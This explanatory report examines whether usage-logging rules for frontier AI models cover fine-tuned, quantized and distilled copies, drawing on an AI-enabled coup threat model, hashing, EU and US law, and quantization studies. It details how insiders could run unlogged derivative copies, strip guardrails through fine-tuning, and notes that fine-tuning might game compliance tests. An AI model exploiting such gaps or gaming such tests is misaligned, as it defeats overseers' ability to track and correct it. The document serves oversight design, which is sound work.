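# Fine-tuned, distilled and quantized copies of frontier AI models and the reach of usage logging

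## What is usage logging for, and what counts as a derivative model?

Usage logging means recording who runs an AI model, when, what they ask it and what it returns. Researchers have proposed it as a safeguard against a developer's own leadership and staff. If a few people inside an AI company can use a model far more capable than any available to the rest of the world, a record of what they do with it gives others some chance of noticing an attempt to seize power. Any logging rule has to say which models it covers. Developers routinely make changed copies of their models, and they can also train new models to imitate old ones. Both count as derivative models, and a rule that names one exact model, though easy to write, may cover none of them.

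### Weights, checkpoints and logs

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that text passes through layers of simple processing units, and that each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The final weights are saved, usually as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model.

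A checkpoint is one saved, exact version of those weights. Developers save many of them, so a brand name is a poor guide to what is running. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface and other software. An auditor would want the strict definition used in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on evaluating and serving models, where a checkpoint is the exact object under test, down to its revision or compressed version.

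Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. A usage log is a record of inference: who ran which model, when, and with what input and output. The relevant users here are insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to a developer's internal models or systems, including the chief executive. Most of the difficulty is in identifying which model was run.

### How developers make derivatives

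Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually with far less computation than the original training took. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large set of radiology images to make it better at reading scans. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, so the developer needs either the weights themselves or access to a service that holds them.

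In LoRA, a variant of fine-tuning that matters for record-keeping, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small separate file, called an adapter, which the software loads on top of them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an adapter works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was trained against.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, like rounding prices to the nearest pound. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version runs on fewer chips. Quantization also requires the original model's weights, but it doesn't always require training.

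Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Because it needs only those outputs, it works without access to the teacher's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The student can have a quite different design from the teacher. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a fine-tuned model, which keeps the internal workings of its base, from a student, which learns the teacher's input-output behaviour but has different internals.

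A derivative can have more than one parent. A student often starts as an existing smaller model, so its parents are that model and its teacher. Developers can also merge several checkpoints by averaging their weights, without new training. A model's lineage is the recorded chain of models it descends from. Giving a model a new prompt or new tools doesn't create a derivative, because the weights stay the same and a log that names them is still correct.

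### Why log the insiders?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. People who want to seize a state have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. They argue that a small group would need far fewer of these people if it had sole use of AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The models of April 2025 were not that capable.

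Someone could gain sole use of a model without any announcement. Developers run new models internally for months before releasing them. They also keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which they train to answer requests that the public version would refuse. In 2025 many employees could use these. Forethought expects fewer people to have access as models become more dangerous, but doubts that the restrictions would bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. This scenario looked less hypothetical a year later, after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a plotter with such a model would need fewer people for some kinds of disruption.

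Usage logs are useful even when models are trained to refuse, because much of what would help a coup looks ordinary in any single conversation. Lobbying is legal, and finding a software flaw is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting it. Some patterns show up only over many sessions. Forethought therefore wants developers to log internal use and review it afterwards, on top of refusals and live monitoring, and to compare what each person did with that person's role and duties. Research that could serve good or bad ends, such as training a model without guardrails in order to test it, could go ahead by default, with a log entry and a careful check later. Jobs that use a great deal of computation would need sign-off from more people.

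The recommendations are stricter for models without guardrails. Staff should have access to them only through an interface that logs and monitors use, or only with permission from several people. Better still, a developer could avoid training such models, or make one for a particular evaluation and delete it afterward. These measures have to work even against the most senior executives, and they depend on keeping the weights secure, since a logged interface records only the use that passes through it.

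A leader bent on seizing power could switch the logging off, as Forethought acknowledges. Its reply is that many such people may be opportunists, who would act only if they found an easy opening, and that a safeguard that is already running and costs little is awkward to remove without an explanation. This argument about human temperament seems right as far as it goes, but nobody has tested it. A footnote gives a firmer limit. Review after the fact helps mainly when the plotter needs many bad responses from the model, and with AI in military systems, a single bad response might be enough for catastrophe.

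Fine-tuning leaves a gap. Forethought concedes that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that acts against the rules set for the original, and that technical staff frequently fine-tune models in their research. It says more research is needed on how to defend against this robustly. In footnotes, it adds that people within a project might use fine-tuning to get a model without guardrails, and that an update to a widely deployed model could also remove its guardrails. It tentatively suggests that developers could monitor and log all fine-tuning, or automatically test every model after fine-tuning to see whether it still follows the rules, although the fine-tuning process might game the test.

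Logging every fine-tuning run would be a real gain, but a reviewer could see only that an employee had trained a new version, not what anyone later asked it. The log would also leave out quantized copies and distilled models. And developers have reasons to keep the scope of any log small. As Forethought notes, security measures of this kind take time and slow people down, and a court can subpoena the logs and use them as evidence against the company.

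### What a fingerprint can and cannot match

Another recommendation that bears directly on derivatives is that developers should take a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training, save it in several safe places, and check regularly that the model still matches it. The suggested method is to hash the weights.

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any practical size into a short string called the digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, specifies a widely used family of these hashes. One of them, SHA-256, pads the file to a suitable length, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and processes them in order, mixing each into the running result of the ones before. The final result is the digest, which is always 256 bits long and usually written as 64 letters and digits. If each model weight takes 16 bits, a block holds 32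 weights, and a change to any one of them alters the result for that block and carries through to the digest.

It is computationally infeasible to construct a file that fits a given digest, or to find two different files that share one. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest. These properties suit Forethought's purpose of detecting tampering, because if the digest still matches, the weights are almost certainly unchanged.

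Digests are unsuitable for finding related models because they carry no information about how similar two files are. Changing the last bit of a single weight produces a digest that looks unrelated to the original.

Fine-tuning changes far more than one weight, even when the overall change is tiny. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of ways to merge fine-tuned versions of a model, reports that one fine-tune moved the weights a distance of 6.34 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). That is less than half a percent of the size of the original weights, which is 1427.2 measured the same way. Yet in the three layers for which the study gives figures, only 6 or 7% of the weights were bit-for-bit identical after fine-tuning.

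Some kinds of training change fewer of a model's weights than others. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The comparison treats two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, whereas a hash would change with any difference. For the model at the top of the range, the unchanged share drops from 96% to about 72% when the tolerance is a thousand times tighter.

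In the same study, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned one model twice on the same data, once in full and once with most of its weights frozen. Every weight in the two resulting models matched to within 0.0001, and the partly frozen model did as well as the other or slightly better on the tests. Users would find the two models nearly identical, but their digests would be completely different.

Adapters cause the opposite problem. The base file stays frozen, so its digest still matches, but the base and the adapter together produce the answers. A log that records only the base's digest therefore misidentifies the model. An accurate entry would have to list the digest of every file the software loaded.

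### One ordinary fine-tune

Suppose a developer keeps its most capable model, without guardrails, behind an internal interface. Every request goes into a log under the SHA-256 digest of the weights, and an outside auditor reads the log each month. The company requires staff to log all use of the model whose weights have that digest.

A researcher on the safety team has permission to fine-tune this model to test whether training it on a few thousand examples of careful medical advice makes it more careful about other things. She starts the run on Monday, and on Tuesday there is a new file on the research cluster. It answers nearly every question as the original does, though how much ability a model keeps after such a change varies and has to be measured. She and two colleagues spend the rest of the week questioning the new model, as the work requires. The new file's digest is not on any list,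 so the log shows no use of the model for those days.

Nobody in this story has done anything wrong, but the auditor can't tell that week from a quiet one, or from a week in which someone with harmful plans was using a file just like hers. On a literal reading of the rule, the duty to log stopped on Tuesday, when the weights changed. Whether the duty should have carried over to the new file depends on what the rule was meant to cover.

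## Does a logging duty lapse when the model's weights change?

A logging rule can identify the model it covers by exact file, by descent or by property. An exact-file rule names a particular file, for example by the digest of the weights, so it does not cover the safety researcher's fine-tuned model. A descent rule covers a listed model and anything made from it, including hers. A property rule covers models with a certain property, such as the amount of computation used in training or the score on a capability test, so it covers her model only if that model has the property too.

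Lawmakers have had to choose between these approaches for other duties, such as assessing a model's risks or securing its weights. The wording they chose is the best available evidence of how a logging duty might continue or lapse when a model's weights change.

Suppose a developer trains a model using 2×10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform). Many AI laws use this total as a stand-in for capability. The developer then makes three derivatives: a 4-bit copy, which takes almost no computation; a fine-tune, which adds 1%, or 2×10²⁴ FLOP; and a distilled student, which takes 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fortieth of the original's total. The student starts from random weights, so its only link to the original is that it was trained on the original's outputs.

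### Risk reports, but no logs

California's frontier AI law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models both apply today. Neither requires a developer to log what its own staff do with a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists what a developer must publish. The main item is a "frontier AI framework", which explains, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and governs internal use of its frontier models. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. An official who reads these documents would learn what the company's policy is and how worried the company is, but not who ran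 which model last week.

SB 53 could impose a logging duty indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promised in its framework to log all internal use would have to do so. But the company chooses what to promise and which models the promise covers, and it can later change both.

The risk summaries may not cover power grabs either. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. An insider who personally directs a model in a plot to take over a government is providing human oversight. Some plots would still meet the definition, for instance if they involved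 a biological weapon, but many wouldn't.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups the three states' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, with no heading for usage logs.

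The EU AI Act's article on logging requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically so that others can trace how they behaved. The article is not aimed at a developer's staff questioning an unreleased general-purpose model.

It is somewhat unclear how far the Act applies to such a model. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a provider (the Act's word for the company responsible for a model) places the model on the EU market. One recital would exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The same recital adds that models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding in themselves. The original in the example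 is large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, so the rules probably cover it even before release, but they might not cover a smaller model that stays inside the company.

### The EU treats a developer's later versions as the same model

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on who owes the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large first training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, stresses that the provider's later changes, including fine-tuning, never create a new model.

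This is about as strong as a descent rule gets for derivatives that a developer makes from its own weights. The amount of computation doesn't matter, so the 1% fine-tune is the same model as the original, and a 50% fine-tune would be too. The 4-bit copy presumably also counts as the same model, since compressing a model for use is an ordinary part of developing it.

Developers can voluntarily sign and follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code similarly defines "model" to include the model's versions. If a logging duty used that definition, the researcher in the earlier example would have no reason to think her new file was exempt.

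The guidelines are more lenient when an outside company makes the change. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that such a company, a "downstream modifier", may become a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of significant change if the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original. In the example, a third is about 6.7×10²⁵ FLOP, about 33 times what the fine-tune used.

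An outsider often won't know how much computation went into training the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate the figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

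The 1% fine-tune, at 2×10²⁴ FLOP, is below the fallback line of about 3.3×10²⁴, but a 2% fine-tune would be above it. Oddly, a company that knew the original's true compute figure could do a fine-tune 16 times the size of the 2% one and stay under a third of that figure.

A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model must document only its changes and the data and computation it added. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

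It would be a mistake for a logging rule to apply the one-third test to a developer's own work. The Commission needed a way to divide responsibility between two companies, and didn't want every business that adapts a model to take on all of its maker's paperwork. A developer that modifies its own model has no other company to divide responsibility with. The test would also exempt nearly every fine-tune that insiders make.

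The guidelines are harder to apply to the student. It has its own first training run and its own weights, so the natural reading is that it starts a new life cycle. At 5×10²⁴ FLOP, it is well above the 10²³ that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model but below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its provider would therefore have lighter duties, and possibly none while the student stays inside the company.

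Two provisions could still bring the student into the systemic-risk category. Another recital counts the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's total, so the computation the teacher uses to write examples should be added to the student's own. This will rarely be enough to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A teacher with 500 billion weights needs about 10¹² operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so the developer of a student trained with 5×10²⁴ FLOP would have to generate around five trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. This power would suit a strong student, but the Commission would have to know that the model existed.

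A rule meant to cover distillation should mention it rather than rely on the Code's word "versions". Developers sell a large model and a smaller distilled one under one brand name, and customers think of them as versions of the same product, so the word might seem to cover both. But a developer could keep an internal distilled model out of its logs by giving it a different name.

### California's two approaches

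California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, had the clearest rule in an American bill on models derived from other models. It applied to both "covered models" and "covered model derivatives".

According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million at the market price of cloud computing, or if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations. The bill's definition of a derivative included most of the remaining cases: unmodified copies, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, copies with less fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

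The original in the example would easily pass the cost test. If a chip sustains roughly 4×10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour, training costs about $280 million. The 4-bit copy would be a derivative because it is a copy changed by something other than fine-tuning, and the 1% fine-tune would be a derivative too. A fine-tune of 15% or more would reach 3×10²⁵ operations and count as a covered model in its own right, if it also met any cost condition. This drafting is good for following a model, because a developer that kept fine-tuning would at some point move the model from one category to the other but wouldn't escape both.

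The developer's central duties applied to both categories. The California Legislature's digest of the bill refers throughout to the risk that a "covered model or covered model derivative" would cause or enable critical harm. The record-keeping duty was less thorough. It required a developer to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the covered model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. If the company never releases the model, it's unclear when that period begins.

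SB 1047 would not have covered the student, because the bill counted only copies of a covered model as derivatives, and the student is not a copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that SB 1047 placed obligations on computing providers and auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers. A cloud company's records might be a useful second source on what an insider had trained. But the bill required checks only on customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and the student needs a twentieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold.

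In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which is also limited to the largest models.

SB 53 has no category for derivative models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

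That way of counting has most of the effect of SB 1047's longer definition. A fine-tune that took only 2×10²⁴ operations has a total of 2.02×10²⁶, so it is a frontier model like its parent, and its developer can't avoid the threshold by counting only the fine-tuning. A 4-bit copy of that fine-tune, or a further fine-tune of it, would inherit the same total. SB 53 is written as a property rule, but it works like a descent rule for anything made from the weights, because a model's total can't fall from one generation to the next.

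Training compute stops carrying over at distillation. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the student's own 5×10²⁴ operations but not the teacher's. The California Legislature expected some version of this problem. It wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

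Lawmakers could have counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's, which would bring the student in the example to 2.05×10²⁶ and make it a frontier model. The same rule would also cover any model that had learned from even a few of the teacher's outputs. Because AI-written text is now common on the web, a large share of new models would qualify by accident. A descent rule based on weights covers only models that started from those weights, but one based on outputs needs a further test, such as how many outputs the student learned from or whether anyone meant it to imitate the teacher.

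### New York had a distillation clause and removed it

New York's legislature tried to write such a test. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models made from them by "knowledge distillation", which National Law Review describes as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this clause applied only when the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

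At the same round prices as before, the student would cost about $7 million to train, so the clause would cover it. If chips rented for less than about $1.44 an hour it would not, though nothing about the student would be different. The price of computation has tended to fall, so a threshold in dollars lets larger and larger students through. (Cooley treats the $5 million as part of the definition of a large developer instead. On that reading the student would count at any price.)

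The word "smaller" is also a weakness, because the clause wouldn't clearly apply if a developer distilled one model into another of the same size. "Similar capabilities" is vague, and someone would have to measure it. Still, of all the rules described here, only this clause named distillation as a way for a model to become covered.

The distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced them as an amendment in January. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, it removed the $100 million condition and the distillation clause, and brought the definition of a frontier model into line with California's. It also moved the heavier duties from companies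 that had spent a certain amount on computation to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A uniform definition helps companies that operate in both states, but it also means that a student model below 10²⁶ operations is now outside both laws, however closely it matches a covered teacher model.

### The federal proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

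The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed definitions. It follows California in defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. The original, the 4-bit copy and the fine-tune would therefore count as frontier models, but the distilled student would not.

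The July text would also make it hard for a regulator to correct the omission. It lets the regulator raise the computation threshold, and requires a review every two years of whether to do so, but does not let the regulator lower it. If distillation improves and small student models match today's largest models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition refers to changes in how a model is deployed, and the bill defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A copy that has been fine-tuned to remove its guardrails and is used only by insiders isn't deployed in that sense. Within 180 days of enactment, the regulator would have to write criteria for what counts as substantial, but it would be working under the same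 definition.

The bill does address internal use elsewhere. A large developer's framework would have to cover how the company decides whether to use a model internally and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July text, large developers would also report on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. As in California, this reporting would not amount to a record of use.

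Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Because the requirement applies at release, it would do little about copies that nobody intends to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to the problem. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The bill's definition of a covered model matters because evaluators would have to test every experiment staff ran if each fine-tune counted as a new model, but if none did, staff could remove a model's guardrails the day after it passed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, describes safety requirements for "frontier" AI but gives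 no threshold and doesn't mention derivatives. Transformer's comparison gives no threshold for either SAFE AI or MONITOR, so the example can't be worked through for those two.

### The example under each rule

In the table, "yes" means that the rule would cover the model, not that anyone would have to log its use.

| Rule | Original (2×10²⁶ FLOP) | 4-bit copy | Fine-tune (adds 1%) | Student (5×10²⁴ FLOP) |
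|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule naming the original's digest | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU guidelines, developer's own changes | Yes, presumed systemic risk | Yes, same model | Yes, same model | Separate model with lighter duties |
| EU guidelines, outside company's changes | Yes, original provider responsible | Modifier does not become a provider | Modifier does not become a provider | Separate model with lighter duties |
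| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes, as a derivative | Yes, as a derivative | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, before amendment | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes, if smaller, similarly capable and over $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer is clearer under SB 1047, whose definition fits a 4-bit copy almost word for word, than under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, which don't mention quantization. Under those three, a lawyer could argue that nobody "trained" the 4-bit file, since the developer only rounded the numbers in an existing one. The better reading is that the copy's weights are the product of the original training run, and all that computation counts. A few words in a logging rule would settle the point.

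Whether a fine-tune is covered also depends on how much compute the original took to train. A model trained with 9.95×10²⁵ operations would fall just under the American threshold. Fine-tuning it with 1% more compute would bring the total to about 1.005×10²⁶, making the derivative a frontier model. A logging rule with the same threshold would then cover the new version but not the nearly identical original.

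### Copies made without permission

In the example so far, the developer made the derivatives. Suppose instead that an employee makes the 1% fine-tune without permission and keeps it on a company server.

The EU's life-cycle rule covers development by the provider or on its behalf, and an employee who breaks company rules is not obviously doing either. If the Commission treated the employee as an outsider instead, the one-third test would apply, and a 1% fine-tune would be far too small to make the employee a provider. Nobody might then be clearly responsible for the copy, although the developer would still have duties for the original, including keeping its weights secure. A court might well attribute the employee's work to the company, as courts often do in other areas of law. But a logging rule shouldn't rely on this, because it would have to apply from the day someone makes the copy,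 before any court has ruled.

This is less of a problem under the American definitions. SB 1047 referred to "a copy of a covered model", regardless of who had made the copy. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later changes that "the developer" applies, so the employee's extra 1% might not be included. But the original run was already above the threshold, and its total also counts for the copy. Who did the fine-tuning would matter only for a model just below the threshold.

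Lawmakers have also addressed unauthorised changes more directly, by requiring companies to report them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists unauthorised access to, or modification of, a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". SB 53 has a similar item, but it applies only if the event results in death or bodily injury, and a report at that point would usually come far too late to help against a power grab. Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, the secret fine-tune would be an incident as soon as the employee made it, even if nobody had used it yet.

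The weak point is the word "unauthorised", because a chief executive can usually authorise a fine-tune or tell someone else to. The copy would then be an ordinary internal project, with no incident to report. If the company's logging policy listed only the original model's digest, use of the copy would not be logged either.

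## How much capability survives fine-tuning and quantization?

An unlogged copy is a serious gap in usage logging only if it can still do most of what the original could. Copies made from the original's weights usually can. A 4-bit copy of a large model typically scores within a point or two of the original on short tests, although it can lose much more on very long inputs or if its weights were rounded crudely. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its general ability, may stop refusing requests altogether, and may outperform the original in the domain it was fine-tuned for.

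### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization moves each weight w to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. If the grid points are a distance s apart, the new value is

s · round(w/s)

and the error is at most s/2, because no number is more than half a step from its nearest grid point. The file holds only the whole number round(w/s), which fits in a few bits, and the software multiplies it by s when it runs the model.

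A grid with b bits has 2^b points, and so 2^b − 1 steps from lowest to highest. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) divide the range of the weights by the number of steps to get the step size, s. They calculate a separate s for each group of 128 neighbouring weights, so an unusually large weight makes the grid coarser only for its own group.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.056 to 0.064. At 4 bits the step is 0.12/15, or 0.008, and a weight of 0.0213 becomes 0.024. At 3 bits the step is 0.12/7, or about 0.017, and the same weight becomes 0.017. At these widths, removing a bit slightly more than doubles the largest possible error.

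Plain rounding treats every weight alike, but some errors affect a model's answers more than others. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run sample text through the model to estimate which errors matter most, then adjust the rounding to limit them. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a reasoning model with 4 billion weights. Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered its average score on six reasoning tests by 11.3 points. GPTQ lowered it by 0.9 points, and with AWQ the model scored 0.7 points above the original, which is probably noise.

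For a model with a trillion weights, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory needed from 2 terabytes to 0.5. Storing a 16-bit value of s for every 128 weights adds about 16 gigabytes. Real files are somewhat larger because developers leave the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, takes up 594 gigabytes, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models With New Techniques*.

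### Reasoning with four bits or three

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a small early error has many chances to grow. Liu and colleagues tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. A 32-billion-weight model lost an average of 0.8 points with 4-bit weights and 3.2 points with 3-bit weights. The smallest model lost more than 10 points with 3-bit weights.

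The models lost more points on harder questions. At 3 bits, the same 32-billion-weight model dropped about 10 points on a set of 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, dropped 15. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces more specialised behaviour, which rounding disturbs more easily. This is a guess from one pair of models, but if correct, it would matter for frontier models, because their developers use reinforcement learning heavily.

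Newer models of about this size seem to do at least as well. Lian and colleagues made four 4-bit versions of Qwen3-30B, whose average scores on reasoning tests ranged from 0.7 points below the original's to 2.5 above. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, and differences of a couple of points mean little because each test had 100 questions or fewer. The choice of method mattered much more at 3 bits. The best method lowered the score by 0.1 points and the worst by 10.4.

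Results for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, are similar. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) compares lower-bit versions with DeepSeek's official 8-bit service and finds no significant drop in performance at 4 bits on most reasoning tests. A 3-bit version that uses more bits for some parts of the network than for others performed nearly as well as the 4-bit one.

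A quantized copy may need more words to reach the same answer. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's chains of reasoning grew by 4% to 43% at 4 bits, depending on the method, and by up to 60% at 3 bits. Liu and colleagues saw no lengthening at 4 bits, only at fewer bits. Longer reasoning mostly means a longer wait, and for most questions a user willing to wait can get from a 4-bit copy what they would get from the original.

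### Long inputs and long tasks

Exam questions are a poor test of the capabilities that worry people about power grabs. An AI agent could need hours to plan a campaign or break into a network, and have to keep track of thousands of pages of documents and program output.

Quantization causes larger losses on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on long written answers. Both 8-bit methods lowered average scores by less than a point. The three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, with the worst results on finding a stated fact in a very long text. With the weakest method, which was the default in popular software at the time, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on one such test, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6.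 A developer that chose a method without testing it could end up with a badly damaged copy, but would find this out quickly by running a long-input test and could then switch methods.

The best recent evidence on agents comes from *NariQ*, in which Kim (2026) quantized Qwen3.8-27B and tested it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks. A typical task takes an agent about 150 tool calls over 50 minutes. In published results for earlier quantized versions, those at 3 bits or below each solved at most 72% as many tasks as the 16-bit original. One of them scored within a point of the original on AIME but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. An auditor who tested that version only on competition mathematics would have badly overestimated its ability as an agent.

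Kim argues that the usual methods measure rounding errors on the wrong text. They use short passages from the web, but an agent's success depends on the tokens it writes itself in the middle of a long job. NariQ measures errors on what the original model wrote in agent sessions, and gives more bits to the parts of the network where rounding does the most damage. The resulting 3-bit and 2.5-bit files solved 47 and 46 DeepSWE tasks, compared with 44 for the original. The small lead is noise, since each file had one attempt per task. At 2 bits, the number of solved tasks fell to 33, and the AIME score dropped from 97.7% to 86.0%.

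| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, average of five tests (Liu and colleagues) | 48.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 | – |
| 32-billion-weight reasoning model, same tests (Liu and colleagues) | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 | – |
| Qwen3-30B with GPTQ, average of six tests (Lian and colleagues) | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | – |
| Qwen3-30B with AWQ, same tests (Lian and colleagues) | 74.8 | 74.1 | 68.4 | – |
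| Qwen3.8-27B with NariQ, DeepSWE tasks solved out of 113 (Kim) | 44 | – | 47 | 33 |

The lowest usable bit width has been falling. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of three models using tools in Polish, found that performance dropped sharply below 3 bits and advised against ever running those models below that width for agent work. Kim's 2.5-bit file appeared two months later. Kim's file doesn't refute the advice, because the models and tasks were different, but a logging rule exempting every copy below 3 bits would already look unwise.

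Some agent results are less reassuring. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization reduced performance by only 1% to 3% on planning workflows and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. Even with the larger loss, a copy would keep most of the original's capability.

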